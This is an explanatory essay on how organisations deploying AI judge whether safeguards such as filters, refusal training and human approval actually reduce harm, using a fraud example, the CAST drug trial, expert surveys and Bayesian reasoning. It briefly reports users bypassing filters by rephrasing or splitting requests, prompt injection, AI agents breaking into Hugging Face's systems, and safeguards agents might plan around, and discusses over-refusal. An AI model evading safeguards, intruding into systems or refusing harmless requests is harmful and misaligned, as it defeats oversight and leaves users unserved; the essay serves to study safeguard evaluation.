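# How AI deployers judge which safeguards work, and what corrects them when they are wrong

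## What it means for a safeguard to work

A safeguard is any measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Organisations that run these systems usually use several at once, such as training a chatbot to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, requiring a person to approve risky steps, and monitoring the system in use. These measures add expense, slow the system or block useful answers, and organisations accept this because they believe the measures reduce harm. The organisations may be right, but they may also be wrong or greatly overestimate the reduction. To find out, they first have to define "working", because a filter can catch bad requests without reducing harm.

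A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are both. A hospital that buys a note-taking assistant built on somebody else's model is only a deployer, so it can decide which staff use the assistant and whether a doctor must sign each note, but it cannot control how the model is trained.

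The word "meant" in the definition of a safeguard leaves room for safeguards that do nothing or do damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, also defines a safeguard by its intended purpose of preventing harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "risk mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Read strictly, that wording makes success part of the definition, so nobody could call a measure a risk mitigation until someone had shown that it worked. Defining a safeguard by its purpose is therefore more practical.

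Common kinds of safeguard act at different points in a system. The limits in the last column come from Bengio and colleagues; the examples are illustrations.

| Kind of safeguard | Everyday example | A known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A chatbot has learned to decline when someone asks how to build a bomb | Less reliable in languages that are rare in the training data |
| Input and output filters | A separate program scans messages and replies, and holds back text that looks like a scam letter | Needs extra computing power; some attacks get through |
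| Human approval | A clerk must confirm each refund before an AI assistant pays it | People trust the system too readily and cannot keep up with fast decisions |
| Access limits | A company opens a model's advanced biology functions only to customers whose identity it has checked | Hard to enforce once anyone can download the model |
| Sandboxing | A coding assistant works on a copy of the files, with no internet connection | Rules out tasks that require action in the outside world |
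| Monitoring | A program flags accounts whose requests resemble fraud, and an employee reviews them | Some misuse is hard to detect; enforcement can hinder useful safety research |

Deployers tend to stack safeguards so that one layer may catch what another misses. This makes it harder to judge whether any single layer works. If refusal training already stops nearly everything that a filter would stop, adding the filter changes little, even if the filter works well on its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes developers testing safeguards separately to find the weak component and together to get a better picture of the system people will use.

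### The effect is a comparison

The effect of a safeguard is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to write scam letters, and 40 people lose money for every million conversations without a filter, compared with 30 with one. The filter prevents 10 of the 40 losses, or 25%.

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as a million conversations. A count of harm means very little without it. If a product's traffic doubles after the deployer adds a filter, and cases of harm rise from 40 to 60, the deployer may conclude that the filter failed, although the rate has dropped by a quarter. The mix of use matters too, because many new customers who only want recipes will lower the rate even if the filter does nothing.

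The other difficulty is that the same million conversations cannot take place both with and without the filter, so someone has to estimate the missing figure from a comparable group or period. Last month's rate may be a poor estimate, because the deployer may have changed the model since then or the fraudsters may have switched to a different trick.

Bengio and colleagues define two terms that depend on comparison with a baseline. The "marginal risk" of a model is the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An "uplift study" compares how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as an ordinary internet search. Both concern how much danger a model adds. The effect of a safeguard is the same kind of quantity, except that it is the amount of danger removed.

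### How 95% and 25% can both be true

Suppose the deployer tested the filter on a set of scam requests before release, and it blocked 95% of them. Suppose also that the test was run correctly and reported honestly. If the filter had stopped 95% of the real losses, only 2 of the 40 would remain, but 30 do. An invented set of numbers can illustrate where the other 28 could come from.

The test requests may not resemble real ones. Suppose that only 20 of the 40 losses began with requests like those in the test set, and the other 20 began with requests that looked like ordinary business letters. The filter stops 19 of the 20 requests that resemble the test set, in line with the test results, but only 1 of the 20 that look like letters, for a total of 20 out of 40.

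Some users will then try again. Bengio and colleagues report that people can still sometimes obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If that happens in 6 of the 20 cases, the product gives no help in the other 14.

Other users switch to a competitor's chatbot, run a downloaded model that no company monitors, or write the letter by hand. If 3 of the 14 do this and their victims still lose the same amount, the filter has prevented 11 losses.

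Finally, the filter can also cause harm. Suppose a woman pastes a suspicious letter into the chatbot and asks whether it is genuine. The filter detects the text of a scam and blocks the conversation, and she pays the scammer. One such case per million conversations reduces the net gain from 11 to 10. Even a very low error rate is enough to cause this. A filter that wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless conversations will block about 1,000 in every million, compared with the 20 it rightly stopped, though most of those 1,000 people will only be annoyed.

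The result also depends on which losses the deployer counts. If it counts only those traced to its own product's letters, it will find 26 instead of 40, a reduction of 35%. That figure excludes the 3 victims of letters written elsewhere and the woman who got no answer.

A test score can also understate how well a filter works in practice. Testers often pick requests that are harder than anything a casual user would try, so a filter with a mediocre score may still stop most ordinary misuse. It may also discourage people from trying at all, which a count of blocked requests would miss. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they note that filters are weak against some attacks. The 95% and the 25% measure different things, and nobody can convert one into the other without further evidence.

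### From the trigger to the harm

Between a safeguard and a reduction in harm lies a chain of events:

1. The safeguard is triggered: the filter recognises the request for a scam letter.
2. The output changes: the fraudster gets a refusal, or a harmless answer.
3. The user's behaviour changes: he gives up, and does not rephrase or go elsewhere.
4. Someone avoids harm: a person who would have lost money keeps it.

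In the invented example, the first two links hold in 20 of the 40 cases, or 50%. The third and fourth hold in 11 of those 20, or 55%. Multiplying these gives 27.5%, and subtracting the one new loss (2.5% of the original 40) leaves 25%. Improving the filter's recognition raises only the first percentage. If most blocked users can get the same letter elsewhere, even perfect recognition will not bring losses close to zero.

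Deployers usually measure the first two links, using a test set before release and their own logs afterwards. The third is partly visible, since a log may contain the same account's next attempt, but not what the user does after closing the window. The fourth affects somebody's money or health, often weeks later, and the person harmed may not know that an AI system was involved.

Industry practice follows this pattern. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run "mitigation effectiveness assessments" to verify that their measures reduce risk as intended. It lists internal safety teams, outside testers who attack the system, access for researchers, rewards for reporting flaws, and exercises that set attackers against defenders. These are good ways to learn whether a safeguard triggers and how easily someone can get round it, but none of them measures actual harm. The forum adds that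 some developers and outside researchers have begun looking for structured ways to turn such results into estimates of the remaining risk, an attempt to reason across the last two links.

The chain is shorter for some safeguards than for others. When a sandbox stops a coding assistant from deleting a company's live database, no user has to change his mind. If the barrier holds, the database is not deleted, so testing the barrier comes close to testing the effect. Human approval is weaker at the second link. The safeguard has triggered once the clerk sees the refund request, but people tend to trust automated systems more than they should (researchers call this automation bias), and a clerk who approves every request changes no output.

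### Proxy measures and the CAST trial

A proxy measure is something people measure in place of harm because it is easier to count, such as how often a deployer's chatbot refuses dangerous test prompts. Everyone who measures something difficult uses proxies, but a proxy can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an unusually clear example from medicine.

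A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the reasoning at the time, which was that extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills, so a drug that suppresses them ought to save lives. Such drugs existed, and the beats were easy to count with a portable recorder, whereas counting deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months.

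The CAST investigators set out to count deaths. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. The investigators began enrolling patients in June 1987. They first gave the drugs openly to find the patients who responded, then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded, as judged by the proxy, in everyone in the comparison.

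In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The difference is roughly 48 additional deaths per thousand people treated. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but this part also ended early because more patients were dying, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a later case report and review.

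A doctor treating these patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the harm. More than nine in ten patients on the drugs were alive after ten months, with their extra beats under control, and those who died had survived a heart attack, after which some deaths are expected. Fainting, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal events would not have helped much as warning signs, because they were about as common with the drugs as with placebo. The investigators found the harm by comparing deaths in the two groups. They did not need to explain why the drugs killed people in order to stop giving them, and they could not.

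Philosophers of medicine disagree about what the story shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* attributes the standard reading to Howick, which is that statistical evidence from trials should outrank reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that this leaves out the drug companies, whose financial interests helped to make the mechanism look more certain than it was. A deployer can accept both readings. A plausible mechanism is weak evidence of an effect, and it is weaker when it comes from someone who profits if others believe it.

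*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's later use, objects that doctors applied CAST's result to many kinds of heart disease that the trial never covered. An effect measured in one population may not hold in another, and a filter that reduces fraud on a public chatbot may do nothing inside a bank. CAST also gives no reason to think that AI filters generally do more harm than good. It shows only that a measure can suppress what comes before a harm without reducing the harm, so the claim that a measure reduces harm needs a comparison to support it.

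### How much is known about current AI safeguards

Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". Without more incident reporting and monitoring, they say, it is difficult to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently organisations apply them. They reach a similar conclusion about technical safeguards such as filters and refusal training, and add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

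They do report progress, though mostly at the first two links of the chain. For example, in prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. By developers' own figures, the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high. These figures measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but not how many people avoided harm.

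The evidence is also uneven. Almost all developers of the most advanced models use adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them, but few real products use methods that inspect a model's internal workings. Bengio and colleagues also call for more research on how well safeguards hold up for different users and organisations, including small and medium-sized firms. A large laboratory's tests of its own product may not show how well a safeguard will work when an employer or a clinic builds something else on the same model.

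Better reporting would not fill the gap for the most severe harms. The safeguards the Frontier Model Forum describes are aimed at events such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped someone make. Such events are too rare for anyone to work out a 40-to-30 reduction, and nobody would want to wait for enough cases to try. Deployers therefore have to rely on proxies and argument, and the CAST problem applies fully because there will never be a placebo group to compare against.

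Bengio and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025. AI agents, including some of OpenAI's, later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, returned to the question in September 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the panel left open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

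## Where deployers get their confidence

Few measurements exist of how well safeguards work, so a deployer that trusts its safeguards usually does so for other reasons. The vendor may have vouched for the product, or its published scores may look good. Other companies may use the same safeguard, or experts may recommend it. The deployer's own staff may have tried the system and liked the results. Often the deployer also hasn't noticed anything go wrong so far.

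Any of these can be evidence, but some are much weaker than they seem. An observation supports the belief that a safeguard works only if it would be less likely with a safeguard that does not work. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose 99% of vendors with a good filter call it effective, and so do 90% of vendors with a poor one. The ratio is 1.1, so a buyer who was 50% confident that a filter is good should move to about 52% after hearing the vendor's claim. Now suppose an independent laboratory runs a test that 95% of good filters and 20% of poor ones pass. A pass has a ratio of 4.75 and should move the same buyer from 50% to about 83%.

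Nobody knows the real percentages, but a deployer can always ask how likely the same observation would be if the safeguard were useless.

### Vendors' claims and published scores

Some vendors' claims are better evidence than the one in that example. If a vendor states that its coding assistant cannot reach the internet, a customer can check, and the vendor risks losing the customer if the claim is false. A promise to pay for specified failures is stronger evidence still, because a vendor with a poor product would lose money by making it. The same vendor could call its product responsible or trustworthy without losing anything.

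Published benchmark scores are harder to fake than verbal descriptions of a model. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone who runs the same test can catch a false score. But a benchmark tests the model by itself, while customers use a product that combines the model with the deployer's own instructions, documents and screens. A model that scores well on the benchmark may still do badly in the product.

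For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build such products about how they judge them. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and most of the participants used models that other companies had trained. Their products included a system for writing up medical consultations, a legal research tool and a chatbot for training support. Some had consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on the finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

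People who build safety benchmarks also have doubts. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them, four of whom worked in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. The industry participants said that companies need safety evaluations for decisions with real consequences but do not use published benchmarks for this purpose. Companies instead rely on internal tests, which they keep changing in response to red teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that make a safeguard fail), user logs and user feedback.

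The published benchmarks had no such connection with products in use. One participant had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but saw little reason to go on. Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly, and he thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. Another participant worried that such benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

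The researchers studied only five people, whom they found through their own contacts and social media, so the study can't show how common any of this is. The participants' doubts are still somewhat credible, because people who have built benchmarks have little to gain from calling them unhelpful. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues cite, practitioners who use benchmarks also generally knew their limits and often found them insufficient for making decisions. Neither study shows that the internal tests are better, since companies rarely let outsiders see them.

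A deployer that buys based on published scores may therefore be relying on numbers that the vendor's own safety staff disregard. The scores can still help rule products out. If a model fails an easy public test of refusing dangerous requests, the deployer has a good reason to look elsewhere. A pass is weaker evidence, because many unsuitable products would pass too.

### Common practice and standards

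A deployer that cannot judge a safeguard for itself may look at what others do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* presents a database of 831 measures drawn from 13 existing frameworks, ranging from content filters and staged releases to whistleblower channels and rules on who may own shares in the company. A list like this can alert a deployer to something it has forgotten. But an entry shows only that someone recommended the measure, and the recommendation may be sensible even if no one has measured its effect.

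A safeguard's popularity would be good evidence that it works if companies tended to find out whether it worked and dropped it when it did not. But they may keep it for other reasons. An insurer may ask for it, or a manager may want to be able to say after an accident that the company did what everyone does. Ten companies that use the same filter provide ten pieces of evidence if each kept it after trying it and measuring the result, but only one if nine of them copied the tenth.

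Recommendations about AI safeguards draw on some of the same evidence. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) listed 27 measures for experts to rate. They chose the measures partly by whether experts had recommended them for similar risks and whether they fitted standard best practice. Their sources for training models to behave harmlessly include documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini team, and for many other measures they cite an earlier survey of experts. This is a reasonable way to collect measures for a survey, but a deployer that treats the developers' practice, a framework based on it and the experts' approval as three separate reasons counts some of the same evidence more than once.

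Formal standards can help if they require a company to demonstrate a result, such as a safeguard passing a specified test. Many only require a process, such as keeping a list of risks and appointing someone to review it. Complying with this kind of standard shows that the company is organised, which probably makes it slightly more likely to have good safeguards, but it doesn't show that any of them reduces harm.

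### What expert surveys measure

Two studies more recent than the survey by Uuk and colleagues also asked groups of experts about ways of reducing AI risks or about how much such efforts might help. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) conducted *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* for RAND, an American research organisation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led from MIT and the University of Queensland, is the largest of the three. Both 2026 studies used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds. In the MIT study, the experts answered anonymously and saw each other's reasons.

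| Survey | Experts | When they answered | What they judged | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 76, out of 303 invited | 2024 | 27 measures for providers of large AI models | Agreement that a measure would effectively reduce each of four risks |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24, all based in the US | January–February 2025 | 11 categories of law and policy | Desirability and feasibility |
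| Saeri and colleagues | 272, from many countries | Late 2025 | 24 risks, in two scenarios | Probability of each level of harm by 2030 |

In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective. These percentages don't measure how much harm filters prevent, because an expert who expects them to prevent a tenth of the harm and one who expects them to prevent nine tenths can both agree.

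Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, so the answers are more favourable than a deployer's own situation would warrant. These assumptions let the experts compare the measures on their merits, but a deployer needs to know what happens when a busy team installs a filter and no regulator checks it. Few respondents had that kind of practical experience. People from industry made up 17.2% of the experts invited and 7.9% of those who answered, or six people.

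The measures with the broadest support included sharing reports of incidents and security problems (70% to 91%), assessing risks before release (70% to 86%) and having outsiders audit models before release (62% to 87%). All of these produce information, so they reduce harm only if someone acts on it. Several experts warned that a company assessing its own product has an interest in releasing it.

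Romanosky and colleagues found much less enthusiasm. Their experts rated most of the 11 categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They rated mandatory audits among the least promising options, and preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks.

The two studies seem to disagree about audits at least partly because they asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether audits would work if the law required them and everyone did their job. Romanosky and colleagues asked whether such laws were desirable and achievable, and their experts doubted that the US federal government would take comprehensive action within five to ten years. Someone could consistently think that a good audit would help and that Congress will not require one. A deployer can't learn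 from either answer how much harm a particular audit would prevent.

Saeri and colleagues came closer to asking how much mitigations would reduce the risks. Their experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, for risks within their own expertise, both under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest level was catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% under business as usual to about 12% with mitigations. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21% to 12%.

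Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as frequencies checked against events, so the figures don't establish that sensible safeguards would nearly halve the risk of catastrophe. They kept the description of the second scenario to one sentence to avoid steering the experts towards a number, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different sets of policies, such as better filters or an international treaty. The difference between the scenarios therefore can't be attributed to any particular safeguard.

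The experts consistently gave lower estimates of harm for the scenario with mitigations, and the fall in expected harm was statistically significant for all 24 risks. This is unsurprising, since the scenario consists of efforts to reduce risk. The size of the fall is hard to interpret. The probability dropped furthest for several risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may be because mitigation is easier for those risks, because it has already begun, or because a high number has more room to fall. Their study design cannot separate these explanations.

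A deployer can use the surveys to decide where to look first without treating them as measurements of its own safeguards. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, who presents the results as a list of things "worth paying attention to now".

### Trying the system out

For many product teams, the most persuasive evidence is their own experience of using the system. Twelve of the 19 practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues began with "vibe checks", informal sessions in which someone tries various prompts and sees whether the answers seem right. Some were quite systematic. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another turned his likes and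 dislikes into a written list of criteria. Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted specialists, such as lawyers who checked legal answers.

Trying a product can reveal obvious faults in minutes, including faults that nobody thought to write a test for. Testers also sometimes sense problems that don't show up in the measurements. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it and then had to withdraw it. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is necessary for systems that give varying answers to questions with no single correct reply. They say earlier researchers treated it as a stopgap until better measures arrived.

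Their argument is convincing for qualities such as tone and usefulness, but less so for rare harm, because a small trial will almost always miss it. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a tester who tries it 50 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. The tester may also fail to recognise a problem when it appears. One team in the study saw nothing wrong with its chatbot until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising.

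Even when a trial reveals a problem, the team may not know what to do. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap", and 17 of the 19 practitioners described it. A poor answer might come from the model, the instructions, the retrieved documents or a combination of these, and a low score does not identify the cause. One participant asked her colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, or how closely its answers follow the customer's documents. The best reply was that they would watch the trend. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

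In that situation the test can only raise the team's confidence, because a bad score changes nothing. Another participant said that findings arrived late in development, and the team decided to launch anyway and deal with the problem later. The participant who had asked about the groundedness score said that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

These practitioners were mostly talking about product quality in general, of which safety is only a part, so we can't tell from their accounts how carefully companies test safeguards. Larger firms have more resources but similar difficulties. Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft using 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by Van der Maden and colleagues, they found that only 36.3% of teams had proper mechanisms for evaluating products built on language models, and 46.5% chose their measures ad hoc.

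Those figures cover the controls teams have in place. To find out whether teams are more confident than their controls justify, a researcher would also have to ask the same teams how confident they are. Burnham describes an AI Risk Index that Slattery is developing, which should provide part of this evidence. It will compare what experts recommend with what developers, businesses and public bodies do.

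### When experience makes people better judges

After a year of running a system, employees may feel that they know what it can and cannot do. Whether they are right depends on what they were able to learn in that year. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people can trust this kind of feeling. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied impressive experts, and although they expected to disagree, they largely agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which requires practice and good feedback.

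An experienced fire commander can often tell that a building is about to collapse, because there are likely to be early signs and he has seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units noticed dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers have no comparable advantage, since the price already reflects any useful public information. In Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasting, which ran for about 15 years, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

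Deployers cannot tell these cases apart by how confident they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure he could tell how each new candidate would do. Kahneman and Klein add that people draw confidence from how well their information fits together, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure of themselves. A deployer has this kind of evidence when a vendor's assurance, an industry framework and an expert survey all draw on one another.

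AI deployment meets the two conditions in some settings but not others. When a sandbox stops a coding assistant from doing its job, the programmer finds out at once, and after a few hundred such cases he may be a good judge of which restrictions get in the way. A doctor who reads the assistant's note right after seeing the patient can catch many of its errors while she still remembers the conversation. Both get quick feedback on the thing they are trying to judge.

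A clerk who wrongly refuses a refund will probably hear from the customer within days, but a fraudster whose refund she wrongly approves has no reason to tell her. Filters have the same problem, because people complain when a harmless question is blocked but not when they get help with a scam. Staff who learn only from complaints will come to think the filter is too strict, and may relax it a little after each complaint, even if it wasn't too strict to begin with.

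The environment also keeps changing. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau, who found that experts do better when the things they judge stay the same. A chatbot may behave differently after its developer updates the model, and people who want to misuse it can change their approach, so what a deployer learned last year may no longer apply.

Skill in one part of a job does not carry over to the rest, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. The manager of a bank's chatbot may be excellent at spotting answers that will confuse customers but unable to tell whether the chatbot is helping criminals, and his colleagues may trust him on both. The experts who estimated the risk of catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues face an even harder task, because they have had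 no series of AI catastrophes to check such estimates against.

Misleading feedback can make people confidently wrong, whereas slow or missing feedback leaves them ignorant. Hogarth, whose work Kahneman and Klein recount, called environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century hospital physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and many did fall ill, but he was spreading the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

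A deployer can create a milder version of this. Suppose it suspects customers in one region of misuse and applies a stricter filter to them. The filter blocks more of their messages, including many harmless ones, and the monthly report shows that the region has the most blocked messages. The deployer takes this as proof of misuse and tightens the filter again, though nobody has checked whether these customers misuse the product more than others.

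Organisations also draw false lessons from the order of events. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) introduced the idea of superstitious learning by organisations. Argyris and Schön explain the term as covering lessons that assume one event caused another because it came first. This mistake is easy to make with safeguards because companies often add them after a bad month. Suppose a company normally receives about four serious complaints a month, receives nine in March by chance and adds a filter. In April it receives four. The filter appears to have more than halved the complaints, but April would probably have been an ordinary month without it.

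Waiting longer would help because the company could compare several months before the change with several months after it, but organisations tend not to wait. *Incremental Organizational Learning from Multilevel Information Sources*, a study of how organisations adjusted an innovative practice while carrying it out, reports that they engaged in superstitious learning and judged the effects of earlier changes too soon. Deployers are under similar pressure because a team that has just installed a filter will want to report that it worked.

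### What a clean record is worth

A long period without a known incident feels like strong evidence that safeguards work, and it can be. Its strength depends on how many times people used the system and how many of the failures someone would have noticed. Deployers can calculate how much each one matters with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a deployer thinks a system causes harm in either 1 of every 1,000 uses or 1 of every 100,000. The deployer has no reason to favour either rate, so it gives each a 50% probability. People then use the system 1,000 times, and nobody reports any harm.

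If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each use has a probability of 0.999 of going well. The probability that all 1,000 go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.368. With the lower failure rate, the corresponding figure is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.990. A clean record is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the system is the safer one. Since both possibilities started at 50%, the new probability of the safer one is:

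0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.368) ≈ 73%

This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. Suppose people notice only one failure in ten, because victims do not realise that an AI system was involved or do not know whom to tell. The rates of noticed failure are then 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The probabilities of a clean record rise to about 0.905 and 0.999, and the probability that the deployer has the safer system is only 52%. The deployer learns about as much from a thousand uses without a known incident as from the vendor's claim in the earlier example.

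A longer record helps, but poor detection makes progress slow:

| Uses without a known failure | Probability of the safer system if people notice every failure | If they notice one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 52% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 57% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 73% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

A deployer that would notice only one failure in ten needs ten times as many uses to reach the same confidence. If nobody would notice a failure, the probability stays at 50% however long the record gets. Most deployers do not know what share they would notice, and some have never tried to find out. Looking for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, gives them more chances to discover a problem.

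A deployer's confidence also depends on how confident it was at the start. After 1,000 uses with perfect detection, a deployer that began 90% sure it had the safer system would be 96% sure, while one that began 10% sure would be only 23% sure. Both would, with good reason, be more confident than before, but they would still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Even a 73% chance of having the safer system may be too low for a product with many users. Over a million uses, the safer system would cause about 10 failures and the other about 1,000. The expected number of failures is therefore about 280, nearly all of it from the 27% chance that the deployer has the worse system. A deployer that treats 73% as "probably safe" and plans for 10 failures ignores most of the harm it should expect.

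A single detected failure would change the deployer's estimate much more than the clean record did. If one of the first 1,000 uses had caused harm, and the deployer was certain to detect any harm, the probability that it had the safer system would have dropped from 50% to under 3%. The example considers only two possible failure rates, and the drop would be smaller if the deployer considered a wider range. But it shows why a company that treated months without an incident as proof of safety should be slow to dismiss its first incident as bad luck.

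The 1,000 uses also have to resemble future ones. If they took place in a pilot with the company's own employees, who had no wish to defraud anyone, they provide very little evidence of how the system will behave when fraudsters try it. A major update to the model raises a similar doubt, because the clean record comes from the old version.

Finally, a low failure rate may have nothing to do with the safeguard. Suppose a library adds a filter to a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and 30,000 conversations cause no harm. The library can be fairly sure that the chatbot is safe for this purpose. But the chatbot would probably have had the same record without the filter, so the library has no evidence that the filter would help on a chatbot that gives medical advice.

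## Safety evaluations before release

A safety evaluation is a test that scores a system's behaviour on chosen inputs. Developers and deployers run these tests before release, and usually report the result as a percentage, such as the share of unsafe answers. Unlike a vendor's assurance, a test follows a procedure that other people can inspect and repeat. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's recommendations from its own experience, explains why that procedure matters. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone designed, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

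To evaluate a system's safety, someone has to define the harm, choose inputs, set the system's configuration, sample its responses, grade them, combine the grades into a score and compare the score with a threshold. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to release a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. It decides in advance to release the chatbot only if fewer than 2% of its answers are unsafe. It then asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and has a second AI model grade the answers. The grader marks 30 of them, or 3%, as unsafe. The chain doesn't yet know enough to conclude that the chatbot failed, even though this result is above its limit.

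### Deciding what counts as a failure

Anthropic separates safety tests from capability tests. A capability test of the pharmacy's chatbot might check whether it knows which drugs interact. A safety test checks whether its answers make harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's examples include a person who seeks instructions for hurting themselves and a person who innocently asks for the right dose of a drug but could be harmed by a wrong answer.

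*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners that takes its examples from cybersecurity, recommends linking a test's design to a threat model, a description of how harm could occur. The pharmacy's threat model might include a parent who confuses milligrams with millilitres and gives a child too much medicine. The test could then ask about children's doses and count an answer as safe only if it states the units and tells the parent when to ring a pharmacist.

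Without a definition like this, testers tend to count whatever is easy to count, such as refusals. Ryan's report *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* sets out the company's case against relying on refusal counts. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm could get an excellent score on such a test while leaving a distressed person without support or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore counts a refusal to talk to someone in crisis as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, the company recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that could enable harm, so a flat refusal is rarely right there either.

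The refusal test in this example lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what its makers claim it does. They claim it measures safety, but a chatbot that never helps anyone would score just as well.

A partial remedy is to measure over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system rejects. A chatbot that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so its failure shows up only in the over-refusal rate. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking its grants, treats both harm and over-refusal as failures.

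An earlier Anthropic post on users' wellbeing reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests about self-harm that involved clear risk, Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7% and Haiku 4.5 to 99.3%. The models refused between 0% and 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics, such as suicide prevention research, so they did not do well simply by refusing everything. Anthropic wrote the requests itself, so the results don't measure what happened to anyone in distress.

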